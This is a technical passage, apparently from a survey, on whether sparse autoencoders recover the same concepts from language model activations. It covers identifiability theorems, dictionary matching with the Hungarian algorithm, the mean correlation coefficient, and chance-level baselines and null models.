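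The trade-off is a weaker relation between models, because Zheng and colleagues recover each concept only up to its own invertible function. One model may therefore contain r where another contains r³. Two such models separate the concepts equally well, but they don't satisfy Definition 4, and the correlation between r and r³ is below 1.

### Sparse changes

A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from the difference between two activations instead of the activations themselves, and it doesn't need labels for how the concepts changed. The descriptions "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each involve five concepts but differ in only three. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* assumes that activations are linear in the concepts, so the difference between two activations is Bδ, where δ lists the changes in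 the concepts and B has one column per concept that can change.

Proposition 1 gives the linear grade, where training determines the concepts up to an invertible linear map. It assumes that the columns of B are linearly independent and that the concept changes span all directions. The first assumption limits the number of changing concepts to the dimension of the activation, but the total number of concepts may be much larger. An autoencoder with one hidden unit per changing concept can reconstruct all differences exactly. Any such autoencoder that does so has the decoder BL for some invertible matrix L and encodes a change δ as L⁻¹δ.

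Proposition 2 gives the strict grade by also requiring that the average number of non-zero values in the code not exceed the average number of concepts that change. Suppose half the pairs differ only in redness and half only in size, so the true average is 1. If the code contains r and r + s, a change in redness affects both values and a change in size affects one, so the average is 1.5. If the code contains r + s and r − s, the average is 2. Both codes reconstruct the data perfectly but exceed the limit. The proof shows that every L other than a permutation with scaling increases the average.

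This depends on two conditions about the changes. The first is that, for each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same include, taken together, changes in every other concept. If redness and size always changed together, r and s would both have non-zero values in every pair, and so would almost any mixture of them. The condition can hold even if all but one of the concepts change in every pair, as long as the unchanged concept is not the same one each time.

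The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. Suppose a quarter of the pairs change only redness (r), a quarter change only size (s), and half change both by opposite amounts. On average, 1.5 of the true concepts change per pair. For a code made of r and r + s, the average is only 1.25, because r + s stays constant in the last half of the pairs. The limit would therefore favour the wrong code.

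In practice, the number of changing concepts and the right limit are unknown, and a count of non-zero values is hard to optimise. The experiments therefore used the sum of absolute values instead, with as many hidden units as the activation has dimensions. On activations from Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, SSAEs had a higher MCC than ordinary SAEs on all eight datasets. The gap was largest on a small dataset with two correlated concepts, where SSAEs scored 0.90 and the best ordinary SAE scored 0.58. It was almost zero on data about a model's refusal to answer (0.62 and 0.61). The MCC fell substantially when there were more hidden units than changing concepts, as expected when the theorem's conditions aren't met.

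Mueller and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the SSAE paper, tested SSAEs on their sentences with four known concepts. SSAEs were among the best unsupervised methods. Their scores stayed the same as the correlation between two concepts increased, while probes' scores began to fall above a correlation of 0.5. But all methods scored well below 1, and on Gemma-2-2B, SSAEs did no better than public SAEs trained on ordinary text.

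### Sparse codes and the spark condition

Ordinary SAEs have no pairs, tasks or filtered datasets, so sparsity alone has to determine the concepts. This requires a dictionary in which different sparse codes produce different activations. Song and colleagues use the spark condition: if f and f′ are codes with at most k non-zero values and Df = Df′, then f = f′, where D is the matrix whose columns are the atoms.

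The condition holds exactly when any 2k atoms are linearly independent. If Df = Df′ for two different k-sparse codes, then f − f′ has at most 2k non-zero values and D sends it to zero, so those atoms are dependent. Conversely, if 2k atoms are dependent, some non-trivial combination of them is zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse codes for the same activation. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest dependent set of atoms, so the condition is that the spark exceeds 2k.

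The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a spark of 3, so they satisfy the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, where the activation (1, 1) has more than one code. A few atoms can make a large dictionary fail the condition. If a language model represents the days of the week on a circle and a dictionary has an atom for each day in that plane, any three of these atoms are linearly dependent. The spark is then at most 3, so the condition fails for every k above 1.

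Hillar and Sommer (2015) proved a theorem, restated by Song and colleagues, that a finite set of codes can determine a dictionary of n atoms up to permutation and scaling. There is a set of k · C(n, k)² codes, each with k non-zero values, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n atoms. If two dictionaries of n atoms both satisfy the spark condition and both reproduce the activations of these codes exactly with k active atoms, they are the same up to permutation and scaling. The theorem allows overcomplete dictionaries, which the theorem of Rajendran and colleagues does not cover.

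The number comes from a counting argument. Suppose that for each choice of k atoms, the data contains k · C(n, k) activations that use exactly those atoms, and any k of these activations are linearly independent. The second dictionary also has C(n, k) choices of k atoms, so at least k of the activations must use the same k atoms there. They span a k-dimensional space, which is therefore the span of k atoms in both dictionaries. The intersections of these spaces then give the line through each atom. For k = 2, the plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 1 and 3 in the line through atom 1.

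### Whether sparse autoencoders meet the premises

Song and colleagues apply the theorem to TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest values in the code and set the rest to zero. They argue that such an SAE has exact sparsity by construction, that training pushes the reconstruction error towards zero, and that the spark condition follows from a round-trip property. This property means that decoding any code with k non-zero values and then encoding the result returns the same code. The spark condition does follow from it, because if Df = Df′ for two such codes, encoding both sides gives f = f′.

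But TopK only ensures that the SAE's codes are sparse, not that a language model's activations are exact sums of k atoms. The reconstruction error shows that they are not. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, Nelson and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length one.

The round-trip property has a more basic problem, because no ordinary SAE with an overcomplete dictionary can have it exactly for k ≥ 2. Leaving out the offsets, let the encoder compute ⟨eⱼ, z⟩ for each atom and keep the k largest values. Take a code with the values fᵢ and fⱼ for two atoms and zeros elsewhere. To return the right value for atom j, the encoder must satisfy

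fᵢ⟨eⱼ, dᵢ⟩ + fⱼ⟨eⱼ, dⱼ⟩ = fⱼ

for all fᵢ and fⱼ, which is possible only if ⟨eⱼ, dⱼ⟩ = 1 and ⟨eⱼ, dᵢ⟩ = 0. If this holds for every pair, the decoder vectors are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than dimensions. The premises of the theorem therefore conflict with each other. If the dictionary satisfies the spark condition, each activation has only one code with k active atoms, and an SAE that reconstructed every such activation exactly would have to find that code. It would then have the round-trip property, which is impossible. An encoder that isn't linear before the TopK step could avoid the conflict.

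The theorem can also assume an impractically large number of codes. For 16 atoms and k = 3, C(16, 3) is 560, so it assumes 3 · 560² = 940,800 codes. For an SAE with 4,096 atoms and k = 40, it assumes more than 10¹⁹⁴, which no dataset could contain. These numbers are sufficient for the proof, but far fewer codes may be enough.

An experiment by Song and colleagues suggests that approximate recovery is possible with less data than their theorem requires and with an imperfect encoder, at least when both the number of atoms and k are known. They drew 16 random atoms in eight dimensions and generated 50,000 activations with k = 3, about a nineteenth of the number in the theorem. These atoms satisfy the spark condition because any six of them are almost surely linearly independent. TopK SAEs reached an MCC of 0.97 with the true atoms, while ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty reached 0.63.

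Results were worse when the SAE had the wrong number of atoms. In a test with 80 true atoms and k = 8, SAEs with 160 atoms still had an MCC of 0.95 with the truth, but only 0.77 with each other. The score against the truth counts only the 80 best-matching atoms, while the score between runs includes the 80 surplus ones, which can differ from run to run. With 800 true atoms and 80 in the SAE, the MCC was 0.75 with the truth and 0.60 between runs. A real language model probably has more concepts than any SAE has atoms, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply there.

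### Allowing for reconstruction error

Nelson and colleagues replace the spark condition by a quantitative one that tolerates errors. For some δ below 1, the dictionary must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Df‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

for the relevant codes f. This is a form of the restricted isometry property from signal processing. The spark condition only says that Df is not zero for a non-zero f with at most 2k active atoms, whereas this condition also says how far from zero it must be.

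The classical version must hold for every set of atoms of a given size, which is far too many sets to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for the atoms active in at least one of two independently drawn inputs. This helps with the days of the week. If no text activates more than one day, two texts activate at most two, and two atoms in a plane are linearly independent unless they lie on one line. But δ may have to be large. If seven atoms of length one are spaced equally around a circle, some pairs are 154 degrees apart, so δ must be at least 0.9.

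Suppose two codes f and f′ for the same dictionary each reconstruct an activation to within a distance η. Then Df and Df′ are at most 2η apart, and if the condition covers all atoms in the two codes,

‖f − f′‖ ≤ 2η/√(1 − δ).

As the error goes to zero, the codes converge to each other. Theorem 3.6 extends this to two separately trained SAEs with different dictionaries. It assumes that both satisfy the condition and have a small error on almost every input. It also assumes that the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and in particular that no two atoms are always active together. The two dictionaries and their codes then agree up to order and sign, with differences that vanish as the error goes to zero. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't involve an impossible number of codes.

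The errors of current SAEs are too large for such bounds to be very useful. For activations of length one, a squared error of 0.166 corresponds to η ≈ 0.41, so the two codes could be 0.81 apart even with δ = 0.

Nelson and colleagues used the theorem to choose three changes to the TopK SAE. They allowed negative values in the code, penalised dictionaries that violate the condition, and replaced the linear encoder with one that corrects its code in five steps. They tested the changes on noiseless artificial data with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. A TopK SAE had a squared error of 0.447, and the matched atoms of two runs had a mean cosine of 0.61. This was partly because the data contained negative values, which a TopK code can't represent with the same atom. Allowing negative values raised the cosine to 0.94, but two runs still shared only 49% of their active atoms on a typical input.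 Adding the new encoder cut the error to 0.001 and raised the cosine to 0.999 and the share of common active atoms to 99.7%. This fits the argument above that a linear encoder can't recover sparse codes exactly from an overcomplete dictionary.

On the activations of Pythia-160M, the new encoder also had the lowest error (0.148), but two runs using it agreed less with each other than two runs using a linear encoder. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, because the more flexible encoder may have good solutions that training doesn't reliably find. That error is also far from zero, so the theorem allows large differences between runs.

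## Matching two sets of concept vectors

None of these theorems guarantees that two real training runs find the same atoms, so we have to measure how closely the runs agree. Two dictionaries from the same layer of one network share a coordinate system, and cosine similarity ignores vector length, so we only have to find each atom's counterpart in the other dictionary.

### The procedure

1. Choose what represents an atom: its encoder vector, its decoder vector, or its values on a set of inputs.
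2. Compute the similarity of every atom in the first set to every atom in the second. This gives a similarity matrix with one row per atom of the first set and one column per atom of the second.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity.
4. Average the similarities of the pairs.
5. Inspect the distribution of the pair similarities.

Step 3 is harder than it looks. Suppose the similarity matrix is:

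| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Row 2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Row 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A greedy method takes the largest entry, 0.9, and removes its row and column. It then takes the largest remaining entry, 0.6, which leaves only 0.2 for row 2 and gives an average of 0.57. Matching row 1 to column 2 and row 2 to column 1 is better, because row 1 drops only from 0.9 to 0.8 while row 2 rises from 0.2 to 0.85. This raises the average to 0.75.

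The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every order. It gives each column an offset, initially zero, and finds the column where each row's entry minus the offset is largest. Here, this is column 1 for both of the first two rows. The algorithm raises the offset of column 1 until another column is equally good for one of them. At an offset of 0.1, row 1's value for column 1 is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the same as for column 2, so row 1 can be paired with column 2 and row 2 with column 1.

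We can also use the prices to prove that no other pairing has a higher total. An entry minus its column's price is at most 0.8 in row 1, 0.75 in row 2 and 0.6 in row 3. The prices add up to 0.1, so no pairing can have a total above 0.8 + 0.75 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.25, which is the total we found.

A simpler method takes each row's maximum and allows several rows to use the same column. The average is then 0.78, but two rows use column 1 and none uses column 2. Taking each column's maximum instead gives 0.77, so the score depends on which dictionary comes first. With equal numbers of atoms, neither average can be lower than the Hungarian one.

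Step 5 matters because an average of 0.8 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.8, or that three quarters of the pairs are perfect and the rest have a similarity of 0.2. Paulo and Belrose found a distribution of the second kind, with one peak at high similarity and one at low. Hungarian matching pairs every atom, even one with no counterpart. In one such pair, with a similarity of 0.44, the first atom responded to abbreviations in legal citations and the second to punctuation marks.

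Song and colleagues checked whether similar vectors have similar meanings. They matched the atoms of two SAEs on Pythia-160M, then used language models to explain each atom and to rate how similar the matched explanations were, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for pairs with a cosine below 0.11, 4.1 for those between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.3 for those above 0.58. Ratings clearly rose with cosine, though each average comes from only 20 pairs.

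Similar explanations don't prove that two atoms have the same function in the network. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026), which matches atoms between layers, adds a more direct test by replacing atoms with their partners and measuring how much worse the language model's predictions get.

### The mean correlation coefficient

The average in step 4, computed from absolute similarities, is the mean correlation coefficient. For two dictionaries A and B, Song and colleagues define it as

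MCC(A, B) = (1/n) · max Σ |⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bⱼ‖).

Here n is the size of the smaller dictionary, the sum is over the n pairs (i, j) in a pairing, and the maximum is over all one-to-one pairings. The MCC is 1 exactly when the atoms of the smaller dictionary are non-zero multiples of distinct atoms of the other.

The measure comes from independent component analysis, where the order and scale of the recovered signals are arbitrary. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* traces this use to Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016). The original version correlates the values of recovered and true signals across inputs, whereas Song and colleagues' version compares vectors.

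Both versions can compare a run's learned atoms with the true atoms or with those from another run. Song and colleagues call the first comparison the ground-truth MCC and the second the pairwise MCC. The ground-truth MCC requires artificial data with known atoms. In their experiments on such data, the two scores rose together during training, and the pairwise MCC served as a practical lower bound on the ground-truth MCC.

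A short calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose the atoms of two runs each have a cosine of c with the true atom t, and all vectors have length one. We can write them as

a = ct + √(1 − c²) e and a′ = ct + √(1 − c²) e′,

where the errors e and e′ are perpendicular to t. If the errors are unrelated, they are nearly perpendicular to each other in high dimensions, and the cosine between a and a′ is about c². With c = 0.95, that is 0.90. But if both runs make the same error, the pairwise cosine is 1 while the cosine with the truth is still 0.95. The pairwise MCC therefore can't detect errors that all runs share, for example if every run merges two concepts that always occur together.

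Researchers also use the pairwise MCC to choose training settings. The sparse shift autoencoder paper uses the median over ten pairs of runs, and Song and colleagues chose the highest-scoring settings for each type of SAE. This is a reasonable way to compare types, but their score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs comes from tuned settings, and other settings may score lower.

### Vectors and values can disagree

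If two atoms a and a′ read the same activations, the correlation between their evaluations is

aᵀΣa′ / √(aᵀΣa · a′ᵀΣa′),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This equals the cosine between the vectors if the activations vary equally in all directions, but generally not otherwise. Suppose they have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation.

| Atoms | Cosine | Correlation of evaluations |
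|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0.98 |
| (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) | 0.98 | 0 |

The first two atoms are perpendicular but give almost the same evaluations, because nearly all the variation is along the axis they share. The other two point in almost the same direction but differ slightly along the high-variance axis, so their evaluations can differ a lot. A high MCC on vectors therefore doesn't guarantee a high MCC on evaluations, or the reverse.

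An MCC computed on values doesn't need a shared coordinate system, but it depends on which inputs are used. Suppose one code contains redness r and size s, and another contains r and r + s. If redness and size are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the MCC is 0.85, as with the sheared atoms earlier. If their correlation is 0.8, the MCC rises to 0.97, although the second code mixes the concepts just as much. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) proves for a class of mixed codes that the MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between the concepts approaches 1.

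Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on sentences in which the known concepts are uncorrelated. They choose the best atom for each concept on separate training sentences, so a chance correlation in those sentences doesn't count towards the final score. They also call the result an MCC, but two concepts may share an atom, so the matching isn't one-to-one.

The MCC can also be too low. Joshi and colleagues built codes that spread each concept over several values, such as the sine and cosine of an angle. All the concepts were fully recoverable, but the MCC was about 0.85 with two values per concept and 0.65 with ten, because it matches each concept to only one value.

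The type of correlation matters if a concept is known only up to a nonlinear function. For a normally distributed r with mean zero, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between r and r³ is 0.77, while the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, is 1. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) defines the MCC with the Pearson correlation for linear relationships and the Spearman correlation for nonlinear ones.

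### Fitting a linear map first

We can also fit a linear map from one set of values to the other before computing the MCC. The map can undo a shear or a rotation, so the sheared and rotated codes for redness and size both score 1 after fitting. The MCC after fitting therefore tests only for linear equivalence. If the MCC is low without the map but high with it, this suggests that the two sets contain the same information but divide it differently among their atoms.

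We should fit the map on some inputs and compute the score on others, since a map with enough free weights can fit any sample. The map should also be between values or activations, because one fitted to the concept vectors can match even random vectors perfectly.

A common alternative is R², the share of a concept's variance that a linear regression can predict from the whole code. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses it, after alignment, to measure recovery of a subspace. R² and the MCC are on different scales, since R² is a squared correlation. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 doesn't increase it, so R² ≤ R, and the sparse shift autoencoder paper has the second inequality reversed when it states that MCC ≤ R ≤ R². The MCC can therefore be higher than R² for the same experiment. Rajendran and colleagues, for example, report an R² of 0.94 and an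 MCC of 0.96. The square root of 0.94 is 0.97, which is consistent with MCC ≤ R.

### Encoder or decoder vectors

Decoder vectors are the natural choice for comparing what atoms add to an activation, for instance when steering. Encoder vectors or codes are more relevant for comparing when atoms respond.

Encoder vectors depend more directly on the rest of the dictionary than decoder vectors do. In the cat and happy example, the reading vector for cat was (1, −1) so that it would not respond to the happy feature. Without that feature, (1, 0) would be enough. The cosine between these two vectors is only 0.71, although the concept and its writing vector are the same. Comparing encoders can therefore miss a shared concept, and atoms with matching decoder vectors can still respond to different inputs.

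Paulo and Belrose matched encoders and decoders separately and counted an atom as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. When the partners differed, both cosines were usually low.

The stricter test can find far fewer matches. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits with three seeds. In one setting, 48.28% of the atoms had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some atom in another run, but only 1.74% met Paulo and Belrose's definition of shared. Their definition also requires a one-to-one pairing, so comparing the encoders may not account for the whole drop.

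### Signed or absolute similarity

As we saw, absolute cosines can confuse an atom with its opposite when codes are non-negative. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) uses signed cosines to match SAEs with such codes, trained on networks that solve physics equations. When a physical quantity was predicted from the atom most positively correlated with it, adding the most negatively correlated atom raised R² by 0.03 to 0.15.

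If codes can be negative, signed cosines cause the reverse problem. An atom whose true counterpart points the opposite way has a cosine of −1 with it, so the Hungarian algorithm will avoid pairing the two and may match the atom to an unrelated one, which is then unavailable to its own counterpart. Computing the score with both signed and absolute cosines can reveal this problem. A large gap between the two scores means that many atoms have their closest match in the opposite direction.

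### One-to-one or many-to-one

The pairing rule seems to matter little for dictionaries of equal size from the same layer. Paulo and Belrose compared Hungarian matching with taking each atom's maximum cosine. Both methods gave the same cosine for the vast majority of atoms, and the fraction of atoms counted as shared hardly changed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, count an atom as matched if its decoder vector has a cosine of at least 0.7 with any decoder vector in the other set. They checked this rule against Hungarian matching. The number of atoms matched under both rules, divided by the number matched under at least one, was 0.978 ± 0.001, so the two rules select nearly the same atoms.

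Two vectors can pass a cosine threshold without representing the same concept. Suppose one dictionary has perpendicular vectors for redness and size, and the other has only an atom halfway between them. That atom has a cosine of 0.71 with each vector, so with a threshold of 0.7, the many-to-one rule counts both redness and size as matched. One-to-one matching pairs the atom with only one of them, but it can still produce false matches. If the other dictionary instead contains the redness and size vectors rotated by 45 degrees within their plane, each original vector can be paired with a different rotated one at 0.71, and both pairs pass.

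A higher threshold allows fewer such cases. If two atoms each have a cosine of at least c with the same third atom, the cosine between them is at least 2c² − 1. For c = 0.9 this bound is 0.62, so only atoms that are quite similar to each other can share a partner. For c = 0.7 it is −0.02, so even perpendicular atoms can.

The many-to-one rule is suited to testing whether a concept occurs in the other dictionary, while Hungarian matching is suited to testing whether the two dictionaries are the same. Suppose one dictionary has ten near-copies of an atom that the other has once. The many-to-one rule matches all ten to that atom, but Hungarian matching finds one good pair and nine poor ones.

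### Unequal sizes and dead atoms

Since the MCC leaves out the surplus atoms of the larger dictionary, adding atoms to that dictionary can never lower the score. Joshi and colleagues show that a code keeping only one of ten independent concepts still has an MCC of 1. Its R², averaged over all ten concepts, would be about 0.1. It helps to report what share of each dictionary has a match, or to divide the total similarity by the size of the larger dictionary.

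Dead atoms, which are almost never active, cause a similar problem. Their directions may reflect little more than the initial weights, so they lower the average similarity between runs with different seeds and may raise it between runs with the same seed. Paulo and Belrose report that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same seed, and suspect that this helped another group match them across layers.

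Removing dead atoms can raise or lower the percentage of atoms shared between runs. Jedryszek and Crook count an atom as alive if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors is above 0.1. In one setting with a penalty on large weights, the shared percentage rose from 12.54% of all atoms to 22.50% of live atoms. In another, it fell from 4.91% to 2.90%.

On the small language model Pythia-70M, the same type of penalty raised the share of living atoms that matched from under 2% to about 35%. But most of the dictionary died, with only 1,699 of 16,384 atoms still alive in one model. For dictionaries of these sizes, the number of shared atoms would rise from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest, so both the percentage and the number of shared atoms are worth reporting.

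### Very large dictionaries

For n atoms, the standard Hungarian algorithm takes time proportional to n³ in the worst case, so doubling n can multiply the time by eight. For 32,768 atoms, n³ is about 3.5 × 10¹³, and the similarity matrix has about 1.1 billion entries, or 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. This is still practical, since Paulo and Belrose matched all 36 pairs among nine SAEs of this size. For 131,072 atoms, the matrix needs 69 gigabytes and n³ is 64 times as large.

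Taking the maximum cosine requires much less computation. Computing the similarities takes about n²d multiplications for atoms with d coordinates, and we can process a block of rows at a time, keeping only each row's maximum. Gerasimov and colleagues chose this rule partly because it takes less computation, as they had 96 SAEs with 16,384 atoms each. We can also estimate how many atoms have a match by comparing a sample of a few thousand with the whole of the other dictionary.

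If we need a one-to-one pairing, we can discard entries below a threshold such as 0.7. The remaining entries often connect only small groups of atoms, and we can match the atoms within each group separately. This maximises the total over the pairs above the threshold instead of over all pairs, so it is better suited to counting shared atoms than to computing an MCC.

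## Telling a real match from a chance one

Hungarian matching pairs up any two sets of vectors, even random ones. Because it maximizes the total similarity of the pairs, their average similarity is usually above zero even when the sets are unrelated. An average of 0.6 can therefore be strong evidence of a match in one comparison and little or no evidence in another. To interpret it, we need to know the typical score for unrelated concepts and for the same concepts learned in two noisy training runs.

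### The best match among random directions

The cosine between a fixed unit vector and a random unit vector in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.036 for d = 768. If we choose the axes so that the fixed vector lies along the first one, the cosine is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average.

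The best of N cosines is larger. In high dimensions the cosine is nearly normally distributed, and the probability that its absolute value exceeds t is at most about 2e^(−dt²/2). Among N random directions, we therefore expect at most 2N · e^(−dt²/2) to exceed t. This number falls to 1 at

t = √(2 ln(2N) / d),

which is an approximation for the best absolute cosine. The number of atoms enters only through a logarithm, so doubling the dictionary barely changes the result, while a space with four times as many dimensions halves it.

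We can check the approximation by computing the median of the best cosine from the exact distribution, whose density is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2).

| Atoms N | Dimensions d | Approximation | Exact median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 3,200 | 100 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 131,072 | 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The approximation is good enough for dictionaries of realistic size, but it fails in eight dimensions, where the cosine is far from normally distributed. With 28 atoms in eight dimensions, the approximate value would exceed 1, the largest value a cosine can take.

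In 768 dimensions, two random directions exceed the usual matching threshold of 0.7 with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the threshold reliably excludes chance matches. In eight dimensions, however, 44% of random directions would have a match above the threshold among 16 others.

### A synthetic test in eight dimensions

This matters for Song and colleagues' artificial data, which has 16 atoms in eight dimensions. On this data, TopK SAEs had an MCC of 0.97 and standard ReLU SAEs had 0.63. The chance level that follows is our own calculation.

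If each of 16 random vectors is matched to the most similar true atom, with repeats allowed, the average similarity is 0.68. A one-to-one pairing can't exceed this, because when several vectors have the same best match, only one can be paired with it. Matching the vectors one at a time, each to the most similar unused atom, gives a lower limit. The first vector has 16 atoms available and averages 0.68, a vector with four left averages 0.51, and the last, with one left, averages 0.29. The average over all 16 is about 0.57. Hungarian matching does at least as well, so the chance MCC lies between about 0.57 and 0.68.

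The score of 0.63 falls inside this range, so it is no evidence that the standard SAEs recovered any of the true atoms. They may still have recovered some, since four atoms at 0.99 and twelve at 0.51 would also average 0.63. Checking this requires the individual similarities. The 0.97 for TopK is far above chance, so the conclusion that TopK SAEs recover the atoms stands. But TopK SAEs recovered almost all the atoms and the standard SAEs may have recovered none, so the difference may be much larger than the two scores suggest.

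### Chance correlations between values

The correlation between two codes on n inputs is also a cosine, taken between two lists of n numbers after we subtract the mean from each. The number of inputs therefore takes the place of the number of dimensions, and Joshi and colleagues derive almost the same formula, √(2 ln m / n), for the chance MCC of m random codes. With 4,096 codes, the formula gives 0.29 for 200 inputs and 0.045 for 8,192 inputs.

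They advise against trusting the MCC when m/n, the ratio of codes to inputs, is above 0.1. This rule fits their worked values, which correspond to about ten codes, but not large dictionaries. With 4,096 codes and 8,192 inputs, m/n is 0.5, yet the chance level is low. They also advise computing each score for a random encoder with the same number of codes and inputs, which works at any size. This should be routine, since 25 of the 62 identifiability papers they reviewed relied on the MCC.

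The formula understates how high chance correlations can be in sparse codes. If two atoms are each active on only one input, and by chance it is the same input, their correlation is 1. A comparison should therefore exclude atoms that are active on very few inputs and report how many were excluded.

### A linear map that fits noise

Comparisons between different models often start by fitting a linear map, and the fitting alone can create a match. Suppose we use linear regression to predict a value from d activations on n inputs. The n observations of the value form a vector in n-dimensional space, and the regression's possible predictions fill a d-dimensional subspace. R² is the fraction of the vector's squared length that lies in this subspace. If the value is unrelated to the activations, this fraction is d/n on average.

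With 768 activations and 1,000 inputs, a fit to unrelated data has an R² of about 0.77. The correlation between predicted and actual values is then √0.77 ≈ 0.88, so an MCC computed on the same inputs after the fit would also be about 0.88. With 768 inputs, the fit would be perfect.

For normally distributed activations, a chance fit has an expected R² of about −d/(n − d − 1) on new inputs. In this example that is −3.3, which is much worse than guessing the mean. Joshi and colleagues tested several measures on random codes and found that R² on held-out inputs stayed near zero at every size they tried, while the MCC and some others rose.

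The pairing is also fitted to the data, so we should choose it on one set of inputs and score it on another. For unrelated codes, the average absolute correlation on 1,000 new inputs is then about 0.025, no matter how many atoms we chose from. We also have to split the inputs by document, because the held-out inputs aren't really new if neighbouring words from the same text are in both sets.

### Null models

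Formulas for chance levels assume that the data meet certain statistical conditions. A null model is more flexible. To use one, we remove the relationship we want to test, leave everything else as it is, and run the whole comparison again. The conclusions we can draw depend on which properties of the data the null model preserves.

Uniformly random directions are the simplest null model, but they are often too easy to beat. Activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and learned atoms can favor the same high-variance directions without sharing any concepts. Suppose 8 of 768 directions have variance 100 and the others have variance 1. Two random vectors drawn with this covariance have a typical cosine of about 0.17 instead of 0.036, and the highest cosine among thousands of vectors rises too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse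 Autoencoders*, draw random vectors from a normal distribution with the covariance of 100,000 activations and scale them to length one. If two dictionaries match better than uniformly random directions but no better than these vectors, they may only favor the same high-variance directions.

They also trained SAEs in which some parts stayed random. One version had fixed random decoder vectors and another had fixed random encoder vectors. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder vectors could move, but only as long as their cosine with their random starting values stayed at 0.8 or higher. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones on four common measures:

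| Measure | Soft-frozen | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from one atom | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Plausible explanations for two atoms therefore don't show that either is a real concept, let alone that they are the same one. But the soft-frozen SAEs still had room to learn, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a vector to turn by 37 degrees. With completely fixed decoder vectors, explained variance was only 0.58 and the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62. The trained directions therefore contribute something, although the usual measures barely change over the last 37 degrees of rotation.

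Soft-frozen SAEs also show why we should compare runs with different seeds. Two of them might start from the same random vectors, with each atom ending at a cosine of 0.8 with its starting vector. Even if training moved the two versions of an atom in unrelated directions, their cosine would be about 0.8² = 0.64, purely because they started from the same vector.

In a separate test, Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known atoms in 100 dimensions, all equally frequent. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that applies the limit on active atoms to a whole batch of inputs, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three atoms with a cosine above 0.8. By our estimate, even three such matches would be practically impossible by chance, so a result can be far above chance and still be a failure. Ordinary TopK recovered 99.9% of the atoms in this test, but only 43% when some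 atoms were much rarer than others.

#### Shuffling the inputs

For values, we can keep both networks as they are and break the link between their inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the inputs of one network, so that the activation for one text is paired with the activation for another, and compute the score again. After K shuffles, the p-value is

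p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairing) / (K + 1).

A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 shuffles, and the test used 200. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the raw score and τ is the critical value that scores from unrelated data exceed at most 5% of the time. Negative results are set to zero. If the raw score is 0.60 and τ is 0.45, the calibrated score is 0.27.

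The correction can be large for measures that compare whole layers. If two unrelated layers each have d uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, their linear CKA on n inputs is about d/(n + d), which is 0.43 for 768 neurons and 1,000 inputs. Wider layers therefore score higher even when they are unrelated. The correction is much smaller for measures based on nearest neighbours. The expected share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in two unrelated networks is k/(n − 1), whatever the width. For ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.01.

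Researchers often compare all layers of two networks and report the best score, which raises the chance level again. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer and then take the maximum, as they do for the real data. In their simulations, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure for several measures. When we compare atoms, too, if we choose a layer, a dictionary size or a pairing because it gives the best match, we have to make that choice again in the same way after every shuffle.

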